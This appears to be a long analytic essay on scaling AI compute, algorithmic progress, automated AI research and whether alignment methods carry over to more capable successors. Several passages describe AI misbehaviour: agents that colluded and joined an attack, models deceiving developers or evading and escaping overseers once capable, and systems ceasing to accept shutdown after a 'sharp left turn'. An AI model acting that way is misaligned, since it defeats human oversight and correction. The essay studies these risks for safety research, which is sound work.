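Aschenbrenner estimated that a leading company could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers in 2027. He started with tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips, each renting for about $1 an hour. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then cost $0.03 per thousand tokens, so the price of one chip-hour bought about 33,000 tokens. At that rate, 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 6,000 tokens an hour, that is equivalent to 170 million people, which he rounded to 200 million. He then set aside half the chips for experiments, which left 100 million.

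Dean's estimate for the end of 2027 seems a hundred times smaller, at one million copies running at 50 times human speed on 6% of the leading company's compute. His table for the last quarter of that year has even lower figures, with 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second.

The next table puts the estimates on a common scale, using Dean's quarterly figures and counting an A100 as a third of an H100.

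| Estimate | Chips running the copies | Tokens a second | Human equivalents at 100 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at the end of 2025 (example above) | 0.85 million H100e | 21 million | 13 million |
| Aschenbrenner, 2027 | About 5 million H100e | 140 million | 83 million |
| Dean, end of 2027 | 1 million H100e | 260 million | 155 million |

Measured in tokens, Dean's estimate is larger than Aschenbrenner's. It sounds smaller mainly because Dean counts fast copies, while Aschenbrenner counts human equivalents. They also assume different speeds for human thought. Dean's figure of 500 words a second at 50 times human speed implies that people think at 10 words a second. His other figures imply about 11 tokens a second, roughly seven times Aschenbrenner's rate. By Dean's measure, his copies would equal 22 million people and Aschenbrenner's about 12 million. Neither rate comes from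 a measurement, so any count of "human equivalents" is uncertain by at least a factor of seven.

The other large difference is output per chip. Aschenbrenner's estimate and the OpenAI example both imply about 25 to 30 tokens a second per H100e, while Dean's estimate implies about 260. Dean assumes inference chips with twice as much memory bandwidth relative to their computing power, and he calculates output from memory bandwidth alone. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, his total would require the chips' full processing speed at 16-bit precision, which the H100e figures are based on. It is more plausible at 4-bit precision, which newer chips can process about four times as fast. For early 2027, when he expects a model five times as large, his total would require more than 80% of even the 4-bit speed. His figures are therefore probably near the upper end of what the hardware could do.

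Aschenbrenner also seems to have converted copies into speed incorrectly. He writes that the company could run a million researchers at 100 times human speed. Steinhardt's rule gives about a million if the company starts with 100 million copies that already run at five times human speed. But 100 million human equivalents at that speed are only 20 million copies, which the rule would convert into about 220,000 at 100 times human speed.

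Dean keeps the share at 6% because he expects research labour to be abundant by then and compute for experiments to be scarce. Aschenbrenner similarly expects that a million times as much research effort would speed up progress only about tenfold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the "AI population" could grow 25× a year after human-level AI if present trends continued. Growth in inference compute would contribute 2.5×, and running equally capable models more efficiently would contribute 10×. This assumes that developers use every gain to run more copies, though they could also choose larger models or longer reasoning.

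### What longer reasoning adds

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The score rose from roughly 20% to 80% with about 100 times as much inference compute, and from 33% to 66% with about 100 times as much reinforcement learning.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, found that the score climbed about half as steeply with training as with inference, so a gain that takes 100 times as much inference would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, improved with longer reasoning in nearly the same way. On other benchmarks, some models level off well before 80%. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so the 100× is an estimate from the charts' logarithmic scale.

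On such a scale, a straight line means each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. For example, if an attempt succeeds 20% of the time at $1, 50% at $10 and 80% at $100, the first 30-point gain costs an extra $9 and the second costs an extra $90.

Longer reasoning can also substitute for a larger pre-training run, up to a point. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2021 experiment with a simple board game, in which ten times as much training compute replaced about fifteen times as much inference compute. They also cite Villalobos and Atkinson, who concluded that a single technique can usually reduce training compute by about a factor of ten if inference compute increases by somewhat more than a factor of ten. If something similar holds for the first superhuman system, its developers could preview a successor with ten times the training compute by letting the existing model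 reason for much longer. To preview one with ninety times the training compute, they would need several techniques whose gains combined.

### Results with a stated budget

The cost of demonstrations of AI research ability is rarely disclosed, but Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed the budget in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, selected 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models each had one attempt at proving or disproving each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours.

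A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra accidentally exceeded the limit of $300 per attempt, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and they were almost twice what the researchers had assumed. Unsuccessful attempts ended up costing $545 to $572. Astra also disproved a third conjecture for $405, which the researchers did not count because it was over the limit. Nearly doubling the limit therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three, although Astra might have paced itself differently if it had been told its true budget.

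Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, and reached five solutions in all.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run at the $300 limit cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five. Including failures, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the three additional ones more than $65,000 each. These figures overstate how quickly returns diminish, because some of the money went into solving the same conjectures again.

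Repeating an attempt helps only if the model has some chance of success. If it solves a problem one time in three, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed about 70% of the time. But Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never solved.

The budget also pays for translating the argument into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier OpenAI proof that filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model that could write the prose proof for $300 might therefore fail the benchmark.

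Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 previously unsolved conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this progress came from spending more, because there is no comparable budget figure for those proofs. Prices for announced successes can also mislead. OpenAI said that Astra had solved ten open problems for roughly $2,000 of tokens, but Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the full price would include any failed attempts and part of the model's development cost.

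### Fewer copies of a more expensive thinker

If each task needs 100 times as much reasoning, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay by Ord, applies this to the day a new model is ready. After training a model on a vast number of chips, developers can use them to run copies of it, which Dario Amodei has estimated in the millions. That number falls if the model's best performance depends on long reasoning. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that the first human-level systems would cost more.

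According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting. The essay considers a sudden deployment of hundreds of millions of copies much less plausible if the first human-level systems are that expensive. At that price, OpenAI's whole cloud bill for 2025, $16.3 billion, would have paid for about 5.4 million tasks, or 15,000 a day.

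This limit may not last long. The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, a $3,000 task would cost about $230 a year later and $18 the year after that. Developers might therefore start with a few slow, expensive copies of the first superhuman system, but be able to run many cheap systems of equal ability before its near successors arrive.

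### What a test at one budget covers

Running ten times as many copies of the same model, with ten times as much reasoning per task, uses 100 times as much inference compute. Developers usually think of the trained model as the thing they validate, and this increase involves no new training run that would prompt them to repeat their tests. The fifth premise, that a method validated at one scale may fail at a larger one, can therefore matter before any successor exists.

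Running more copies of a model makes rare failures happen more often. Suppose a model does something harmful in one out of a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of missing the problem, but a million copies that each complete ten tasks a day would produce about ten harmful actions daily. These failures may also come in clusters, because the copies have the same parameters and whatever triggers the failure in one is likely to trigger it in others.

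Copies can also affect one another, which a test of a single copy cannot show. One copy might pass a bad plan to others, or several might each complete a harmless-looking part of a harmful task. In August 2026, METR reported that many OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated and taken part in an attack on another company.

Longer reasoning changes what a model can do, so a test at a small reasoning budget may miss a dangerous ability. Astra, for example, solved Erdős problem 548 in one of three attempts, so a tester who stopped after a single failure would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't solve the problem. The effect of longer reasoning on a model's willingness to follow instructions is less clear, because the model has more time both to check its work against the instructions and to find a way around them. A benchmark such as FrontierMath Erdős measures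 only ability, so developers would have to test instruction-following separately at each budget.

Faster copies are harder to supervise. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, the copies that work on research produce about 260 million tokens a second. A person reads perhaps five tokens a second, so about 50 million people would have to read without a break to keep up. Dean assumes the company will use other AI models as monitors. They would use a tenth as much compute as the models they watch and check about half of all tokens, which would take 2–4% of the company's compute. The monitors would also need validation at the speed and volume of the system they supervise.

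Developers could test at several budgets and extrapolate. That works reasonably well for average scores, which often follow a smooth line, but poorly for rare failures. Testing at large budgets is also expensive. A thousand test tasks at $300 each cost $300,000, and at 100 times the budget they cost $30 million. They also take longer. One of Astra's successful attempts on problem 1 lasted 84 hours.

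The cheaper option is to run the system only under the conditions in which it passed its tests, by capping the number of copies and the reasoning budget and limiting communication between copies. A company can enforce these limits on its own servers, although it gives up revenue or research progress whenever it has chips to spare. Nobody can enforce them on an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run as many copies, and let them reason for as long, as their hardware allows.

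## Better algorithms, and what a tenfold increase buys

Developers can also get more from the same chips by improving how they train their models. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, and a year later its researchers can reach the same ability with a third as much. If they use the full 10²⁷ FLOP again, they get a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the old methods. The new run's effective compute is therefore 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is its physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the first run.

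Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI trained with about the same compute and released five years later. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho infers from how scores rise with compute that efficiency improved by 2× to 5× a year. Over five years, that compounds to between 30× and 3,000×, which is how much more compute OpenAI would have needed to get the same score with 2020 methods.

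Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although better training data contributes to it as well.

### Why estimates of progress differ

The most widely used estimate, 3× a year, comes from a 2024 study led by Ho and covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5× from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimates 6× with its main method. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

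| Source | What it measures | Annual gain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks completed | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Ho and colleagues | Score on the combined index | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho's own guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Least compute needed to match an existing score, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |

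MIRI measures how quickly other developers can catch up. For each level of ability, it tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach that level, and how fast that minimum falls. The median across levels is 16× a year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60×. But developers who are catching up can use larger models that already exist. In distillation, for example, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Counts of training compute usually leave out the larger model, so the reduction looks like algorithmic progress. Developers of a successor at the frontier may have no larger model to use, so MIRI's rates probably overstate what they would gain.

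The result also depends on the level of ability researchers choose as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* illustrates this with an example from image recognition. If the target is easy, early models can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If it is hard, early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach it, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the improvement.

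There is also too little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken alone, that comparison implies that efficiency rises by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, every year. Statistical models smooth out such cases, but they rely on assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. He now accepts that this could have badly biased his estimate in either direction.

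A more basic difficulty is that some improvements help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments Ho describes, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the efficiency gain would be more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from switching to Transformers and from balancing model size and training data better. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from using a few old discoveries at ever larger scale. But the evidence is thin, because no training run in the experiments exceeded 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the last five orders of magnitude are extrapolated.

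Better data is the other likely explanation. Models kept improving while the training compute of the best ones hardly grew, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than a design that helps only at larger scale.

A range of 3× to 10× a year seems reasonable for successors at the frontier. Informal estimates fit the lower end of this range. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× in 2025.

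### Three years of effective growth

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind combine algorithms with hardware in a single product. Computing power per dollar improves 1.5× a year, investment in hardware grows 2.5×, and algorithms become 3× as efficient:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10× a year and note that the figure is at the low end of published estimates. The first two factors multiply to 3.75×, close to the growth they report for the largest training runs. With 6× for algorithms instead of 3×, the product would be about 22× a year.

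*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies 4.5× a year for training compute by 3× for algorithms to get 13.5×. MacAskill and Moorhouse then multiply by another 3× for improvements made after pre-training, such as better use of tools, to get more than 30× a year. This last 3× is the weakest part of the estimate because it comes from an informal figure that Anthropic published without explanation. The 6× and 10× estimates already include some of these gains, so multiplying them by this 3× would count those gains twice.

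Both products describe recent growth. For successors, physical compute will probably grow more slowly, by about 18× over three years in the central projection, with a range of 10× to 90×. The next table shows how many orders of magnitude of effective compute this would give at different rates of algorithmic progress.

| Physical growth over three years | No algorithmic progress | 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
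|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 18× | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 90× | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

Even at 3× a year, algorithms improve 27-fold in three years, more than physical compute grows in the central projection. A developer who validated an alignment method on the first superhuman system and expected successors with 18 times its training compute could face systems equivalent to ones trained with almost 500 times as much.

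The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate however fast compute grows. They could improve much faster if AI systems take over the research, or more slowly if researchers lack compute for their experiments.

### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems can replace human AI researchers, each improvement in algorithms also improves the research workforce, which then finds the next improvement sooner. Many writers call the resulting acceleration a software intelligence explosion, because it would need little or no new hardware.

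Whether the process accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research at a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the larger workforce finishes it in the same time, and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If it takes four times as much work, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and progress keeps slowing. If it takes only 1.4 times as much, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating until it meets some other limit.

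Published estimates differ on whether the feedback would lead to acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse, drawing on work by Tom Davidson and others, think acceleration is about as likely as not. They also think there is much room for improvement, since language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. In their rapid scenario, the feedback multiplies effective training compute by a million within a decade.

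Others expect gains of that size in a single year. Applying Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration to progress of 3× a year would yield nearly five orders of magnitude in one year. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives a median estimate of about six orders of magnitude for the first year after a company fully automates its AI research, if the company goes as fast as possible. On that estimate, algorithms alone would add more effective compute in one year than any combination in the table adds in three.

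Ho is more sceptical and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude in one year at about 15%. He points out that several earlier estimates assumed algorithms had improved only 3× a year. If the true rate was 10×, the same research effort produced about twice as many orders of magnitude of progress, and an explosion is more likely. But the estimates also credited researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs, which makes an explosion less likely. On balance, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but still possible.

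### Compute for experiments

The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and small models are often a poor test. Many methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and some make sense only at a large scale. For example, teaching GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, even if someone had thought of it then. A laboratory with a million automated researchers and a fixed number of chips might therefore produce far more ideas than it could test.

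Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take this objection to its limit in their model, where compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress. In the long run, the model gives:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra compute speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute doubles every twelve months instead of every six, algorithms also take twice as long to double in efficiency. A hardware slowdown therefore slows growth in both the size of training runs and the efficiency of algorithms.

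In the central projection, the compute of the laboratory behind the successor grows about 2.6× a year, compared with roughly 4× a year for OpenAI recently. On a logarithmic scale, that is 70% of the earlier rate. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, it would fall from 3× a year to about 2.1×, and effective compute would grow about 180-fold over three years instead of almost 500-fold.

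Whitfill and colleagues also apply the model to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. If past trends continued, AI systems could do month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. With the slower compute growth, they would reach that point in 2033. Adding human researchers to the model as an input changes the results little. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

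This supports the objection only if the model's main assumption is right. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, because they assume that no amount of AI labour can make up for missing compute.

People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers learn more from each experiment. Greenblatt notes that the best research scientists at AI companies use compute far more productively than the median ones. If so, an automated workforce at the level of the best humans could speed up progress with the same number of experiments. It might also improve training data, or find algorithms that help at every scale and take little compute to test. Ho doubts the last possibility, because people have already looked hard for such algorithms, but he concedes that a vast number of highly capable AI researchers might succeed where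 people have not.

It is unclear from past data how far labour can replace compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe one inconclusive attempt to estimate this from changes in relative prices. They suggest that laboratories randomly vary the labour and compute that research teams get and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

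### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into three links and multiply their strengths. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more able, and more able models add to research effort. If the product is greater than one, AI progress can keep accelerating even if human labour and compute do not grow. If it is less than one, the feedback speeds up progress but cannot keep it accelerating on its own.

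They make a rough calculation from public data. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3× a year, so they set the strength of the first link at 1. For the second, they use the finding that multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raises a model's ECI score by about 6.5 points. The last link then has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra point would have to make AI research at least about 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents became available.

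A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index. For an acceleration to sustain itself, those 15 points would have to make research ten times as productive. At a 9% gain in productivity per point, they make it nearly four times as productive.

On these figures, the strength of the whole loop is about 0.6, which is still large. Suppose a laboratory expands its research enough to make its algorithms ten times as efficient, a gain of one order of magnitude. The better models then help it find another 0.6 orders of magnitude, those gains lead to 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.5. The laboratory could therefore make more than twice as much progress as the initial expansion produced, without an explosion.

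The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on the estimate that algorithms improved 3× a year. If algorithms had improved 6× a year while research effort grew 3×, the first link would be about 1.6 times as strong, and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 9%, the same as the estimate. At 10× a year, the threshold would fall to 7%, and AI research would already have passed it. But research effort may also have grown faster than 3×. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If effort did grow faster, each unit of it achieved less, which would raise the threshold.

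The 9% comes from weak evidence. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported about 4 times for one of its models. Anthropic also found that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Human review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, warns that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also faults Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

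Benchmarks show faster gains, but on narrower work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one test, and that fifteen months later they had almost completely solved the test. The test supplies each paper's code and data, so it measures whether a system can repeat research, which is easier than deciding what to study.

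METR later found that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one, which suggests that the feedback has grown stronger since these data. Cunningham and colleagues had already noted that it was increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Outsiders may not be able to tell when it starts. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. It also says that information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to publish.

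An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. If engineers already use 50% of a chip's capacity, AI systems can at most double that share. Once such gains run out, progress depends on the parts of research where AI systems help less. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a case in which AI systems become very good at improving algorithms, partly because results are easy to check, while their other abilities improve much more slowly. Effective compute would then grow by several orders of magnitude without a matching improvement in most of the systems' abilities.

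### What one order of magnitude buys

Greenblatt tries to express a tenfold increase in effective compute in human terms, using the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people in a profession differ in skill. If skill follows the usual bell curve, someone one SD above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone two SDs above is better than 98%. In a field of two million people, the best person is just under five SDs above the median.

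Greenblatt estimates that each order of magnitude yields 1.2 SDs of skill, three times as many copies, and copies that run 1.25 times as fast, all at once. A developer could choose a different mix, such as fewer copies with more skill. He describes the 1.2 as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars", and he estimates it in several ways.

- **Exams.** GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, by his estimate. It scored 1.2 SDs higher on the American law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT and 1.9 on a calculus exam. The gains work out to about 1 SD per order of magnitude.
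- **Reasoning models.** OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about 1 SD above the previous one in programming and mathematics contests. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt guesses that the earlier step was about as large.
- **Brain size.** People whose brains are one SD larger, or about 12%, score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size would be about 20 such steps, and so 6 SDs of IQ. With other assumptions about how brain size corresponds to compute, he gets as little as 3.
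- **Go.** During one training run, AlphaGo Zero rose from about the level of the thousandth-best player to slightly above the best player with less than three times the compute. That suggests up to 4 SDs per order of magnitude, although comparing two points in the same run can make progress look too fast.

Greenblatt gives the most weight to the results from language models. These all measure ability within the human range, on tests with clear answers, and they compare models that differed in algorithms as well as compute. The estimates from brains and Go suggest the gain could be several times larger, but brains differ in more than size, and Go is a single game with fixed rules.

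### Separating compute from algorithms

Another measure is the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plots these lengths against training compute and finds that a model with ten times the compute can do tasks about five times as long. When the data include only four GPT models, the figure is 3.2×.

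The title includes "kind of" because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms. Qwen2 72B had about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. A line drawn through models from different years therefore overstates the effect of compute, because it includes improvements that came from algorithms.

Researchers can separate the two by comparing models of different sizes that the same developer trained with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues did this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. With algorithms held fixed, the length of tasks the models could complete rose in proportion to compute to the power 0.454, so a model with ten times the compute can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long.

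The two results agree fairly well once algorithms are included. At 5× a year, training compute takes about 17 months to grow tenfold. Algorithms improving 3.5× a year become about six times as efficient in that time, so effective compute rises about 60-fold. With the exponent of 0.454, tasks would become about 6.4 times as long, compared with 5× in the forum post.

The ECI shows a similar pattern in different units. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, and Cunningham and colleagues report that this rate has stayed nearly constant across many orders of magnitude. Steady exponential growth in compute therefore produces linear gains on the index. But points on the index do not measure usefulness. If each point makes AI research 9% more productive, for example, linear gains on the index become exponential gains in research productivity.

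### A successor with two orders more

The next table applies these estimates to a successor with 100 times the effective compute of the first superhuman system. It also shows the central projection combined with algorithms that improve 3× a year, which gives 2.7 orders of magnitude.

| Measure | 2 orders more | 2.7 orders more |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 2.4 SDs | 3.2 SDs |
| Number of copies | 9× | 19× |
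| Speed of each copy | 1.6× | 1.8× |
| Length of task completed | 8× | 17× |
| Points on the ECI | 30 | 40 |

The first three rows are grouped because Greenblatt estimates that the same increase would produce all three gains. The other two rows are separate ways to measure the change.

Greenblatt guesses that when AI systems fully automate AI research, they will be about as good as the field's tenth-best human researcher, who is about half an SD below the best. Two orders of magnitude would then take a successor to roughly 2 SDs above the best human. Finding a person that far above the median would take about 400,000 Earths, each with two million people in the field.

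Greenblatt also considers a model based on rank, in which each order of magnitude improves a system's place in the profession by a factor of 20. Two orders would improve it by a factor of 400, from tenth best on one Earth to the best on 40 Earths. The two models predict similar progress up to the level of the best humans but very different capabilities for a successor. He prefers the SD model beyond the human range, though he thinks it may overestimate the speed of progress around the level of the best humans.

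The fourth premise, that more compute makes systems materially more capable, therefore has good support up to about the human level. Beyond that, the estimates extend a trend into a range where almost nobody has data, though they still give some sense of scale. GPT-4 was one to one and a half orders of magnitude above GPT-3.5, so a successor two orders above the first superhuman system would differ from it by more than GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5. If research automation added six orders, the gap would be about as large as the one between GPT-2, which could barely write coherent answers, and GPT-4.

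### The case for diminishing returns

The gains could be smaller than this if compute becomes less productive. Whitfill and colleagues found that an exponent that falls as compute grows fits their data slightly better than a constant one, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two families of models. In forecasts that use the falling exponent, slower compute growth delays AI systems' ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. Genewein and colleagues also note that performance on a given benchmark usually rises quickly and then levels off, and that some simple scaling laws have broken down.

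Greater skill may also achieve less than expected. Greenblatt thinks that in some fields a system 6 standard deviations better than the best human might not accomplish much more than that person. A doctor cannot diagnose a patient more accurately than the available tests allow, and being cleverer does not help anyone predict a coin toss. In AI research, the best people achieve far more than the good ones, so the returns to skill probably do not stop at the top of the human range. But Greenblatt considers it plausible that they fall sharply a little beyond it.

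Go is one of the few activities in which computers far surpass the best humans. Greenblatt estimates that a Go program trained today with 10²⁵ FLOP would have 1,000 to 100 million times the effective compute needed to beat the best player, and he expects that it would easily defeat the best player from a billion Earths. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won. Writing algorithms and proving theorems come closest to Go in this respect, because a computer can quickly check much of the work. In medicine or politics, where results take years and nobody can repeat the experiment a million times, two more orders of magnitude of compute might improve performance much less.

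## Arguments over whether alignment methods carry over to larger systems

The fifth premise is that an alignment method validated on a smaller system may fail on a larger one. The most widely used method in recent years has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated behaviour more common. RLHF turned raw language models into usable assistants. But a near successor may have 10 to 90 times the training compute of the first superhuman system, as well as better algorithms. Nobody has tried RLHF, or anything that might replace it, across such a gap at that level of ability.

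People who expect alignment methods to work less well on larger systems give three main reasons. Overseers may no longer be able to judge the system's work, the system may have options that its predecessor lacked, and stronger optimisation may exploit flaws that weaker optimisation did not.

### Work that people cannot judge

*AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that if a system knows more than its overseers, its plans will rely on facts they don't have, so they cannot work out a plan's consequences by reading it. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

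In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that current alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise AI and people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI started a research programme on this problem, giving it four years and 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

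In the "Superalignment" chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on that programme, imagines a superhuman system writing a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. A human rater would not be able to tell whether the code contained a security backdoor, so there would be no basis for rewarding or penalising the system. Good ratings were already becoming expensive by 2024, when an expert who could handle difficult science questions cost about $100 an hour.

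Yudkowsky expects human raters' mistakes to do more harm in training than random noise would, because the mistakes are regular and predictable. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, for example, a model that learns from their ratings learns to sound confident. It reproduces their errors more closely as it gets better at predicting their ratings.

Judging work is often easier than doing it, which helps somewhat in supervising more capable systems. Aschenbrenner notes that a paper can take months to write but only a few hours to assess. He also points out that GPT-3 could not reliably catch misbehaviour by GPT-4, so the advantage disappears when the capability gap is large enough.

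If developers had validated an alignment method on the first superhuman system, they would already have tested it against some of the difficulty of aligning superhuman AI. Current models are a weaker test. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike says that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Whether the method carries over to a successor depends largely on how developers validated it. The result holds only as far as people can judge outputs reliably if they relied on human judgement, and for tasks with checkable answers if they used a computer to check them.

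### Options that a smaller system lacked

A system that cannot evade its overseers will comply in every test, whatever goals it has learned. A more capable successor might find a way to evade them, and its developers would then discover goals that no earlier test could have revealed. Yudkowsky argues that some problems will appear only at this point, because a system has no reason to try to escape until it expects to succeed.

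He also tries to estimate how many problems will appear late. One of these problems is that a system behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If we know nothing about when such problems arise, we can guess that this one comes in the middle of the order and about half of the others appear after it, though different assumptions would give a different fraction. Developers could try to create the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all of the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately, and find solutions that still work on the real system.

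In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI expects AI systems at some point to become competent far outside the situations they trained on, as humans are and chimpanzees are not. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and predicts that alignment will fail to carry over when it happens. He illustrates it with a fictional company that trains its systems in video games. The systems follow instructions, let designated characters shut them down, and answer moral questions correctly, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. The systems then become far more capable and stop behaving this way.

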